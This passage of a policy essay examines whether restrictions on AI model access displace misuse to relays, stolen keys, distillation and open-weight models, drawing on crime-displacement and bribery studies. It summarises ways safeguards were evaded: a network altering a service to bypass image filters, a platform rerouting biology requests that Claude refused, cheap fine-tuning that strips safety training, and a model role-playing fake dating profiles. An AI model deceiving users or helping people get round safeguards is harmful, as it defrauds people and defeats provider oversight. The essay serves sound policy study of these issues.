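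On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) made a more detailed accusation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3.

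Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at private meetings in Chengdu in July, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

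### How much distillation explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If Washington is right, closing the relays would leave open-weight models much further behind and less able to replace restricted ones, but the gap would change little if distillation is only one factor.

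Neither side has proved its case in public. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which favours sanctions against the distillers, acknowledges that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory, and that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American companies targeted. The September advisory adds the support of three government agencies but has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month.

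The agencies don't discuss how little time Moonshot had to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and returned on 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Moonshot had about 18 days to collect the answers and train on them. That is enough to refine a nearly finished model, but very little of the work of building a 2.8-trillion-parameter model could have depended on Fable 5. Moonshot may have learned more from older Claude models, which the agencies also list.

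Anthropic's totals are also inconclusive. MiniMax collected almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, which suggests that a laboratory's progress doesn't depend mainly on how much it copies. But the totals cover only Claude and only the campaigns that Anthropic detected, and a small number of well-chosen answers may be more useful than millions of routine ones.

The Decoder argues that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation of distillation. Fable 5's classifiers could explain this weakness, because a developer that trained on Fable 5's answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few working attacks. However, a developer that had simply concentrated on ordinary coding would produce the same pattern. If the distillation explanation is correct, a provider's filters limit what a copied model can learn as well as what users can obtain directly.

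Anthropic is more pessimistic, arguing that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. Both arguments can be partly true. The new model can learn general coding or planning skills from harmless answers that the filters allow, and later apply those skills to harmful tasks. It keeps the original's refusals only if its developer chooses to train them in.

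The most direct evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.AI. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but it was still not ready late in the month. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is one anonymous account of one delay, but it suggests that at least one leading developer of open-weight models had come to rely on answers from American models, though not that it would be helpless without them. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

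Distillation also makes the leakage rate harder to interpret. Counting relay traffic would give Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges the same weight as any other customer's. If those exchanges improved an open-weight model, everyone who downloads it benefits, including people who have never used a relay. The improvement can spread further when other developers build on the published weights. Just Security cites an analysis that found Chinese laboratories were already building on such weights to adopt abilities extracted by a few of their rivals.

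The access restrictions did not create the motive for distillation. If Anthropic sold Claude in China, Moonshot would still gain from training on its answers, and could collect them through accounts in the names of ordinary Chinese businesses. The ban pushes that collection into relays, where Anthropic has more trouble identifying who is using Claude. It may not make the answers more expensive, because relays charge less than the official price. It is therefore fair to say that relays weaken the restrictions by helping to improve the substitutes, but it is much less certain that the restrictions have made the substitutes better than they would otherwise have been.

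Restrictions could also have helped Chinese developers improve their models by sending them paying customers. Any customers who accepted Alibaba's or Zhipu's invitation to leave OpenAI in 2024 brought revenue that could have paid for better models. Zhipu, now Z.AI, earned $105 million in 2025, and CAISI notes that its revenue had doubled every year since 2022. That growth began well before OpenAI's block, so the block can't be its main cause, though it may have helped sustain it.

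### The chips behind the substitutes

Chinese AI developers depend on the United States because they train many of their models on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, whereas a Taiwanese firm could pay a bribe in Vietnam without needing anything from the OECD's members. Anthropic argues that distillation also requires advanced chips, both to collect answers on a large scale and to train on them. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it has long supported export controls, but Reuters also concluded that distillation can't remove the need for advanced computing power.

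The United States had restricted the sale of such chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. Renting was legal because the Commerce Department did not regard remote use of computing power as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that Nvidia would have needed a licence to ship to China.

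A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will sell significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as based where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is still covered, as it is under Anthropic's ownership rule.

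"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer between buildings. Small customers can keep renting, but training a model as large as K3 would take far more chips than the threshold allows.

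Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Commerce Department sees a risk of diversion from those countries. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt from that requirement. While tightening control over the means of training models, the department gave up a tool for controlling the models themselves by removing an export classification for model weights. The classification dated from January 2025, and the department had never planned to enforce it after that May.

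People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one person said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources and were made within days of the rule taking effect. Companies hurt by a rule may also exaggerate the damage to get it relaxed, or understate it to reassure investors.

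If Moonshot's forecast is right, the average gap between its best model and closed models would grow from seven months to ten. This assumes that closed models improve steadily and that each new Moonshot model is four months behind them on release. With six months between releases, Moonshot's best model falls from four to ten months behind before its successor arrives. With a year between releases, it falls from four to sixteen months behind. The delay adds an average of three months to the time that restricting a closed model can gain. Another developer's release could shorten that, but Moonshot's main rivals in China are subject to the same rule.

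The rule slows the development of future models but does little to restrict existing ones. Anyone who has K3's weights can keep running and altering them, and a host in Europe that serves K3 to European customers isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company. Developers can also try to use fewer chips. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that holds up in independent tests, the rule will hinder Z.AI less than the company's delays suggest.

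Chinese companies may also find intermediaries for chips, as barred users have for Claude. According to The Business Times, *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so using a middleman doesn't exempt the arrangement, just as paying a bribe through a distributor doesn't exempt it from the Anti-Bribery Convention. But the supplier needs a licence only if it knows who will use the chips. Although American export law counts wilful blindness as knowledge, a chip supplier several contracts away from the final user can often say truthfully that it didn't know who that was. Many of the firms whose local agents paid bribes in Vietnam could also say truthfully that they didn't know about the bribes.

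## Whether misuse, and not only ordinary use, moves

The busy trade in resold access does not show that misuse has moved to relays. Relays' known customers are mostly developers, students and academics, but that partly reflects where researchers looked. Zhang and colleagues found relays by searching the code behind academic papers. Qian profiled customers through informal conversations, in which someone running a fraud is unlikely to admit it. Misuse could account for a tiny share of relay traffic or a substantial one.

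Direct evidence of misuse comes mostly from providers and cloud companies, which can investigate accounts on their own services but publish only some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases of misuse are the most notable and novel, not typical. Such cases can show that offenders use a route, but not how many do.

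### Resold and stolen access

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a scheme that resold access to its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models. By February 2025 it had identified several members of the network, which it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four people who developed or supplied the tools, one each in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the network used paying customers' stolen login details, altered the service to bypass its safeguards, and sold access. The buyers used OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

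Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes seven of the buyers, four of whom made harmful images. The other three, who apparently live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access unlawfully but do not seem to have made anything that breached Microsoft's terms, so even this network seems to have had some customers who were not misusers. We cannot estimate a misuse rate from these seven, because Microsoft was looking for people who made harmful images. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one proxy had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members of the network trying to blame each other.

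Many of the buyers were not subject to a country ban. Microsoft places some of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Switzerland. But the service was open only to customers who met Microsoft's eligibility criteria, and its filters blocked sexual images. The network offered a way around both restrictions, at the expense of the customers whose login details it had stolen.

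A fraud run from China is the clearest case of misuse through relays. Anthropic describes an app studio that operated more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio claimed that everyone on the apps was human and sold users coins to keep messaging. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who took video calls to ease suspicion. The studio got most of its access to Claude through Chinese resellers, though its employees also held some accounts directly. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

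The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. A direct account would probably have worked just as well for the fraud until Anthropic closed the account. The resellers gave the studio access to Claude and a supply of replacement accounts, but not a more compliant model.

Other offenders used stolen API keys instead of a reseller. These keys are the credentials a customer's software uses to identify itself to a provider. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, took donor and membership records, and published a searchable database of people linked to a political movement. The month-long campaign relied entirely on stolen keys.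 Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

Sometimes the intermediary is the offender. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Customers who already had Anthropic accounts had presumably come for the discount, not because Anthropic had barred them. Other people could then misuse the stolen accounts, so even ordinary use of an unofficial reseller can help offenders.

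### Virus research through relays

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. A military research institute was to carry them out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not sell Claude. The platform sent their requests through American servers and a service that keeps no record of what users ask. Its developers had also used Claude to help build the platform, through resellers and accounts under invented names.

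Claude refused some of the scientists' requests, so the developers added a fallback that sent those requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and their own test failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. The platform therefore offered customers both routing to Claude, for requests it would answer, and replacement by another model for the rest.

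Another relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene that helps it evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed the work, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

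It is uncertain whether any of this was misuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and research like theirs can lead to vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic also does not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Its search of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is the closest thing to a published misuse rate for barred users, and it suggests that most scientific use is harmless even at these institutions.

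Some users reach a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's. It did this through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, the traffic included surveillance activity by a user it considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. This user had chosen a Chinese substitute but received Claude. An interviewer would therefore have recorded that the user had replaced Claude with a Chinese model, while Anthropic's servers recorded use of Claude from outside China.

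### Offenders with accounts of their own

Many of the offenders whom Anthropic caught had not bought access from a reseller.

| Who | Where | What they used Claude for | How they got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising agency | France | About 70 fake news sites that took whichever side clients paid for | Its own account |
| Technology company | Turkey | A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Its own account |
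| Consultant to the state intelligence service | Mali | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | One subscription |
| Lone operator | Bangladesh | Invented news for rural voters | 29 accounts in rotation |
| Three state propaganda institutions | Iran | Planning and writing influence campaigns | Accounts registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers |
| Freelance engineers | Russia | Software for armed drones that pick their own targets | Accounts reached through rented servers |
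| Virologist | An unnamed barred region | Planning experiments on bird flu in mammals | An account reached through American servers |

The country rules affected how the Iranian and Russian users reached Claude, because they had to disguise their location. But a VPN or a rented server does not put another customer's name on the account. Anthropic could still read each offender's requests together and connect them to one person or organisation, which it often could not do with a relay. This makes direct misuse easier to find, so it could appear more often in Anthropic's cases without being more common than routed misuse.

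The French and Turkish companies were themselves intermediaries, since they sold influence campaigns built with Claude. Anthropic (2025) lists a similar service, a bot that helped swindlers write messages for romance scams. Clients of such businesses get some of the distance that Bio-Rad got from its Vietnamese distributor, because somebody else does the work and can take the blame. But nothing suggests that the clients were unable to get Claude themselves. They may have wanted deniability, or lacked the staff to run a thousand fake accounts.

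OpenAI's cases also come from both barred and permitted countries. Four of the ten in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) probably originated in China, where OpenAI does not sell access. A suspected job scam came from Cambodia and spam comments apparently came from the Philippines, and OpenAI sells access in both countries. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Someone who already uses several models can do without one fairly easily, but using several does not show that any provider had refused them access.

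Only one of the cases Anthropic describes, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is consistent with vetting and stronger classifiers keeping offenders out. However, Fable 5 had been back on sale for only two months when the period ended, so investigators may not yet have found any offenders who used it.

### Whether a restriction caused the move

A restriction displaces misuse only if the offender would otherwise have used the model directly. The dating-app studio might meet this test, since it was in China and bought from Chinese resellers. Anthropic says the studio used them to get large-scale access and to evade both its country restrictions and its usage rules. But even if Anthropic had sold Claude in China, a business sending millions of messages would still have wanted the resellers' low prices, and a fraudulent one would still have wanted someone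 else to replace its accounts. Anthropic does not say which reason was decisive.

Cost and concealment explain the use of stolen keys better than country restrictions do. Anthropic notes that a stolen key can be resold, lets an offender work at someone else's expense, and makes the activity look like the owner's. All three advantages would exist without any country restriction. Some offenders who used stolen keys did not need them to get access. The ShinyHunters affiliates had begun their attacks before they moved their work onto a victim's keys, and a Russian-speaking extortion group had keys of its own but automatically switched to those it stole.

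That extortion group is also the clearest case of a criminal responding to a restriction on who may use a model. It wanted a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and the restriction pushed it towards intermediaries. The group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, apparently hoping that one of them had access. It obtained ordinary keys from one company but, according to Anthropic, never reached the unreleased model.

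The order of events is clearest in the chikungunya case. The developers sent requests to another model because Claude had refused those requests, and they returned through new accounts after Anthropic closed the old ones. But the scientists may not have been misusing Claude. The dating apps were plainly misuse, but the studio may have chosen resellers for reasons other than restrictions on access. No case here combines successful misuse through an intermediary with good evidence that a restriction on access caused it.

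Displacement can also leave an offender with less help. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. The researcher got much less help than a stronger model could have given, though a count of conversations would show no drop in use.

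### How often blocked crime moves

Criminologists have long studied whether burglars move to the next street when one is well protected. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. They looked for displacement of this kind and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the area or group the measure protects. Diffusion can happen because offenders overestimate how far the measure reaches, or because they decide crime is no longer worth the effort.

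Many of the evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results of all 572 checks.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
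| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All kinds | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, however small. It is not a leakage rate, which would be the share of the crime prevented in one place that moved to another. In 13 of the evaluations, researchers could compare the increase in crime elsewhere with the reduction in the protected area. Where crime did move, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction, which corresponds to a leakage rate below 1.

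Later reviews of policing in high-crime areas likewise found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. In a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, researchers found diffusion in 23% of the 383 surrounding zones and displacement to a new place in only 2%.

Diffusion makes the leakage rate negative. If a measure prevents 100 crimes where it applies and 10 more nearby, the rate is −10 ÷ 100, or −0.1, and crime falls by 110. Diffusion could also occur with AI misuse because companies share information about offenders. After closing the dating-app accounts, Anthropic told the other companies whose models the studio had used. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was mass-producing political posts disguised as the views of ordinary citizens. One provider can therefore help reduce misuse of another's model, though a tip can do little about open-weight models that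 offenders run themselves.

Microsoft claims that its action against Storm-2139 had a deterrent effect. After a court let it seize a website central to the scheme, members of the network began to speculate about who the defendants were and to blame one another. Offenders who feared being caught might behave this way. But Microsoft doesn't give the number of harmful images before and after the seizure, so we can't tell from its account whether the buyers stopped or found another supplier.

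Whether offenders move depends on how motivated they are, what they know how to do, and what other opportunities they have. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says that casual offenders often give up, while career criminals and people who need money for an addiction are more likely to persist. In London, street closures and intensive policing reduced prostitution in one area with little sign that the women moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the work only because it was an easy way to earn money, and they left it. New identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud without any apparent increase in other crimes.

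Someone who misuses AI may find it easier to move than a burglar does. A burglar in an unfamiliar district has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, whereas a fraudster who loses access to Claude can type much the same request into another model a few minutes later. But some of Storm-2139's customers may have been casual offenders who would not have searched long for another supplier. The 26% could therefore be too low for professional fraud and too high for opportunistic misuse.

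The crime figures are also least reliable where offenders move abroad or online. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that displacement may go undetected if offenders move to places that supply no data or switch to crimes such as internet fraud. Researchers usually look for displaced crime in the streets around a protected area, which makes sense for burglary, but the nearest alternative to a restricted AI model may be on a server on another continent.

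### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would count confirmed misuse by route and by the offender's country, before and after a restriction, and compare the change with that in a similar group the restriction did not affect. The routes would have to include direct accounts, relays, stolen keys, rival providers and companies that host open-weight models. Providers already hold part of this data. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarised the activity on each.

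Suppose a provider introduces identity checks in one country but not in a similar one. These invented figures show confirmed cases of misuse in the six months before and after the checks began.

| Country and route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With checks: direct accounts | 100 | 40 |
| With checks: all other routes | 50 | 80 |
| Without checks: direct accounts | 100 | 110 |
| Without checks: all other routes | 50 | 60 |

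In the country with checks, direct cases fell by 60 and other cases rose by 30, so a before-and-after comparison gives a leakage rate of 0.5. But misuse was growing anyway. Judging by the country without checks, there would have been 110 direct cases and 60 others if the checks had not been introduced. The checks therefore prevented 70 direct cases and caused 20 others, so the leakage rate is 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29.

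The comparison works only if the checks do not affect the second country. If the checks raise the price of accounts, relays may charge more in both countries, and misuse through relays may fall in both. The researchers would then mistake an effect of the checks for the background trend. The comparison with non-member firms in Vietnam had the same problem.

A provider could get better evidence by randomly choosing which accounts to put through identity checks first, among those that meet the same risk criteria. Anthropic already checks only some customers, so randomizing the order need not reduce the number it checks. The provider would then see whether offenders it had checked were more likely to reappear through relays than those it had not yet checked, and other companies could look for them on their own services. The results would apply only to identity checks, and a ban on a whole country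 might affect people differently.

Existing restrictions offer weaker tests of whether misuse moves. Researchers could compare Chinese-owned and Japanese-owned companies in Singapore before and after Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule. But few cases of fraud or hacking are likely to come from established companies, and the rule didn't change access for offenders in China, whom Anthropic had already barred.

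Even with a good comparison group, misuse through relays would be harder to detect and attribute, because relays pool their customers' requests. Qian argues that this also weakens Clio, Anthropic's system for finding suspicious patterns across many accounts. Clio detected a network of spam accounts because their requests were alike, but it is less likely to detect one offender's requests scattered among other customers' requests. Investigators who trace a stolen key find its owner rather than the thief, and when people run an open-weight model privately, its developer has no record of the use.

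Uneven detection biases the leakage rate in a predictable way. If detection does not change over time,

measured leakage rate = true leakage rate × (share of outside misuse detected ÷ share of inside misuse detected)

Suppose the figures in the example were the true totals, and investigators catch 80% of direct misuse but only 20% of the rest. They would see direct misuse fall by 56 cases and other misuse rise by 4, and calculate a rate of 0.07 instead of 0.29. With the same detection, a true rate of 2 would look like 0.5, so a restriction that increased total misuse would appear to have reduced it.

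The restriction could also change detection, because a provider that has just barred a country will probably look harder for relays serving it. If there are 60 routed cases both before and after the restriction, but the share that investigators catch rises from 20% to 30%, the number of detected cases rises from 12 to 18 without any displacement. American prosecutors may have distorted the global bribery figures in the same way.

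Some misuse routed through intermediaries may go uncounted even when a provider closes the account. Anthropic says that its general measures against account abuse often catch accounts tied to Chinese proxy networks, like those the dating-app studio used. If it bans such an account for resale before anyone examines the requests, any fraud committed through the account isn't counted as misuse. To estimate how much is missed, investigators would need to take a random sample of the accounts closed for resale and check what their customers had been doing.

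The small number of cases also makes it harder to tell whether misuse has moved. The 832 banned accounts amount to fewer than 70 a month worldwide. Spread evenly over ten countries and three routes, that is about two a month for each combination of country and route, and a change from two to three could easily be chance. To get enough cases, several providers would have to pool their records under common definitions, which would raise privacy problems and reveal each company's failures to its rivals.

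Researchers could check the providers' figures against other evidence. Victims report scams and break-ins whichever model the offender used, so their reports do not depend on whether a provider can identify the user behind a relay, but victims rarely know whether AI was involved. Researchers could also ask convicted offenders whether they had tried to buy access directly and why they chose another route. Police could compare the offenders' answers with the payment records and software on seized computers.

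A list experiment like the one in Vietnam could estimate how many relay customers have harmful aims without asking any of them to confess, but it would work poorly if such customers are rare. The Vietnamese survey measured something that a quarter of firms had done. If the number of activities that people report has a standard deviation of about one, researchers would need roughly 160,000 respondents to distinguish a misuse rate of 1% from zero. The worst offenders would also be the least likely to take part.

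## Whether the bribery finding carries over to AI

The bribery studies reported two kinds of displacement. Firms outside the Convention bribed more, and some firms inside it passed their bribes to Vietnamese subcontractors. The case for expecting the same from AI rests on four premises:

1. The restriction binds some parties and not others.
2. Demand for the restricted thing persists.
3. Parties that the restriction does not bind can supply it.
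4. Getting it from them costs less than giving it up.

If any of these fails, little displacement should follow. If all four hold, some should, but the premises don't settle how much.

### Testing the premises

| Premise | Bribery in Vietnam | Relays | Hosted open-weight models | Fine-tuning services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only some are bound | Yes | On paper no, in practice yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand persists | Yes | Yes for ordinary use, less certain for misuse | Yes for ordinary use, less certain for misuse | Mainly among people whom models refuse |
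| Unbound parties can supply it | Yes, anyone with money | Only with the provider's accounts | Yes, but a weaker model | Yes, for open weights |
| It costs less than giving up | Often | Usually, in money | Depends on the task | Yes for small models, less clear for the largest |

The Convention placed no duty on a Vietnamese distributor or a Taiwanese manufacturer, but a provider's terms forbid resale everywhere, so a relay operator breaks them. Operators are hard to reach, however. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 relays they studied, and that only one relay had a valid company registration in China. A host that serves K3 isn't subject to Anthropic's terms.

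Restrictions on AI models most constrain the people who obey them, including those who defend computer networks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, considers a government limiting its own firms' use of foreign open-weight models. Adversaries would not necessarily face the same limit, so defenders could lose tools that attackers kept.

In bribery, much of the demand comes from officials, who still want money after a law deters some of the firms that used to pay. Crippa and colleagues cite research in which officials turned to illegal businesses for bribes instead. Demand for AI comes from its users. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without supervised alternatives push that demand into informal channels, and cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. In the survey, 69% of organisations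 suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that a ban does not end ordinary use, but an employee who pastes a memo into a forbidden chatbot isn't committing fraud, and one such employee is enough to put an organisation among the 69%. Some would-be misusers may have been interested only because a capable model was easy to access.

On cost, the comparison a misuser faces is

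gain with the substitute − cost of getting and using it > gain without AI

Suppose a swindler makes $1,000 a week with Claude and $600 writing every message by hand. A relay that occasionally fails brings in $900 and costs $50, leaving $850, so the swindler uses the relay. If the only alternative were an open-weight model that brought in $700 and cost $150, the swindler would clear $550 and go back to writing by hand. The misuse of AI would then stop, but the fraud would continue on a smaller scale.

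Relays easily meet this test on price, since most charge far less than the provider. Open-weight models vary more. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the largest ones mainly help well-resourced misusers, because they require computing power and expertise. A paid host's customers need neither, however. Fine-tuning a small model costs almost nothing. Gomes cites researchers who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, for less than $0.20. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so many misusers don't need to pay for fine-tuning at all.

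### A single source

Any firm or agent can supply the money for a bribe, but Claude comes only from Anthropic, even when a relay sells it. Anthropic could therefore in principle end its resale altogether.

No other company is in that position. Markovic reports that Team Cymru, a security firm, confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning and later raised its count to more than 80,000. The relays in its study used 457 networks. No hosting company served more than about 11% of the relays, so shutting down the largest host would leave at least about 89% running.

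Team Cymru gave the relays' internet addresses to the providers, but blocking those addresses will probably catch some relays and miss others. Team Cymru saw only 17 relays send traffic directly to Anthropic. The others may have been reselling other companies' models, or they may have passed requests through another server whose address isn't on the list. The most popular relay program lists 26 commercial sponsors, seven of which sell connections through household internet addresses. Relay operators would have a use for these connections if they expected providers to block known servers.

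Anthropic's control is also limited because it sells Claude to the public in most countries, so a relay that loses an account can return as what looks like a new customer. When only a small group has access to a model, outsiders have far fewer accounts to buy or steal. The extortion group that attacked roughly thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never reached it. Having a single supplier therefore makes a large difference when a model is limited to vetted users, but much less when it is on general sale.

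Once released, open weights resemble money in that they have no single source. Future releases, however, depend on the few developers that can train a model close to the frontier, and each of them can decide to keep its next model closed. A host in Europe can run K3 for years without Moonshot's help, but it depends on Moonshot to release K4.

### What a blocked offender leaves behind

In the hypothetical bribery market, a firm from a non-member country found a bribe worthwhile once its rivals had stayed out. Crippa and colleagues express a firm's expected gain from seeking a contract as p × b, where p is its chance of winning and b is the contract's value. When firms from member countries drop out, p rises for the remaining firms while b stays the same.

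Blocking a fraudster usually creates no such opening for others. If Anthropic closes the accounts of a studio that runs fake dating apps, another studio's chance of deceiving someone hardly changes, because there are far more potential victims than the two studios can reach. Without competition for victims, restrictions on AI should rarely cause one fraudster to replace another, so the best-known result of the bribery research is the least likely to carry over.

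Misuse for hire is an exception. A French agency ran about 70 fake news sites for paying clients, and a client who loses that agency can still spend the money on another. Hackers also compete, at least for a few days, when they try to exploit the same flaw before its owner fixes it. In both cases, removing one offender can raise another's p.

Rivalry is much stronger among the companies that supply AI. When OpenAI prepared to block Chinese developers in 2024, Alibaba and Zhipu invited them to switch, much as a Taiwanese firm might approach a hospital that Bio-Rad had stopped bribing. But the Taiwanese firm would win the hospital's business by bribing it, and the bribery studies counted that forbidden act itself. Alibaba gains from any new customer, and most of its new customers are presumably writing ordinary software. Misuse increases only if some of them are misusers and the new supplier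 refuses fewer requests, or monitors use less closely, than the old one did.

### A new wrongdoer or a new tool

A swindler who switches from Claude to K3 is the same wrongdoer using a different tool, whereas a Taiwanese firm that bribes in place of a German one is a different wrongdoer.

Criminologists call the first kind of change perpetrator displacement, but they seldom report it. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a research review, identified it in only one study. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or handing over information and access cards. Even this case looks partly like routing, since the traffickers now needed an insider. Employees who resell their employer's access to Claude play a similar role.

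In a corrupt market, the leakage rate could exceed 1 because the firms that replace those that left may bribe more often. If blocked AI misusers merely switch tools, there is at most one displaced misuser for each one blocked. The rate can then exceed 1 only if the new tool serves them better than the old one, or if the workaround attracts people who would not otherwise have misused AI.

Gomes's main worry is that activity moves from services that someone can at least partly audit to ones with minimal oversight. A weaker model can be more useful to a misuser than a stronger one if it stays available for longer. Suppose a provider closes a misuser's direct account after a month, while an open-weight model is half as effective but runs undisturbed for three months. The misuser can then do one and a half times as much harm with the open-weight model. That advantage is smaller for offenders who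 can easily replace a closed account, because they were never limited to one month.

The reasons for hiring an intermediary also differ. A German firm could bribe a Vietnamese official directly but hires a subcontractor to reduce its risk of prosecution. A student in Beijing uses a relay to get access to the model. If Anthropic sold access in China, the student would need a relay only to save money.

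The finding about subcontractors may apply better to misusers than to the ordinary users who make up most of the known relay trade. A swindler in a permitted country can open an account directly but may prefer one in somebody else's name, for the same reason that the German firm prefers a subcontractor. However, these misusers use intermediaries to avoid being identified and banned, a threat they would face even without country restrictions.

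### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a certain closed model, each causing one unit of harm, and that a restriction bars all of them. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Half of the people give up. Another 200 use a relay, which is 80% as effective as direct access, and 300 use an outside model that is 50% as effective. The remaining harm is

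(200 × 0.8) + (300 × 0.5) = 160 + 150 = 310

Half the people are displaced, but harm falls by 69%, so the leakage rate is 0.5 when measured by people and 0.31 when measured by harm. Other assumptions give quite different results.

| Assumption changed | Remaining harm | Fall in harm |
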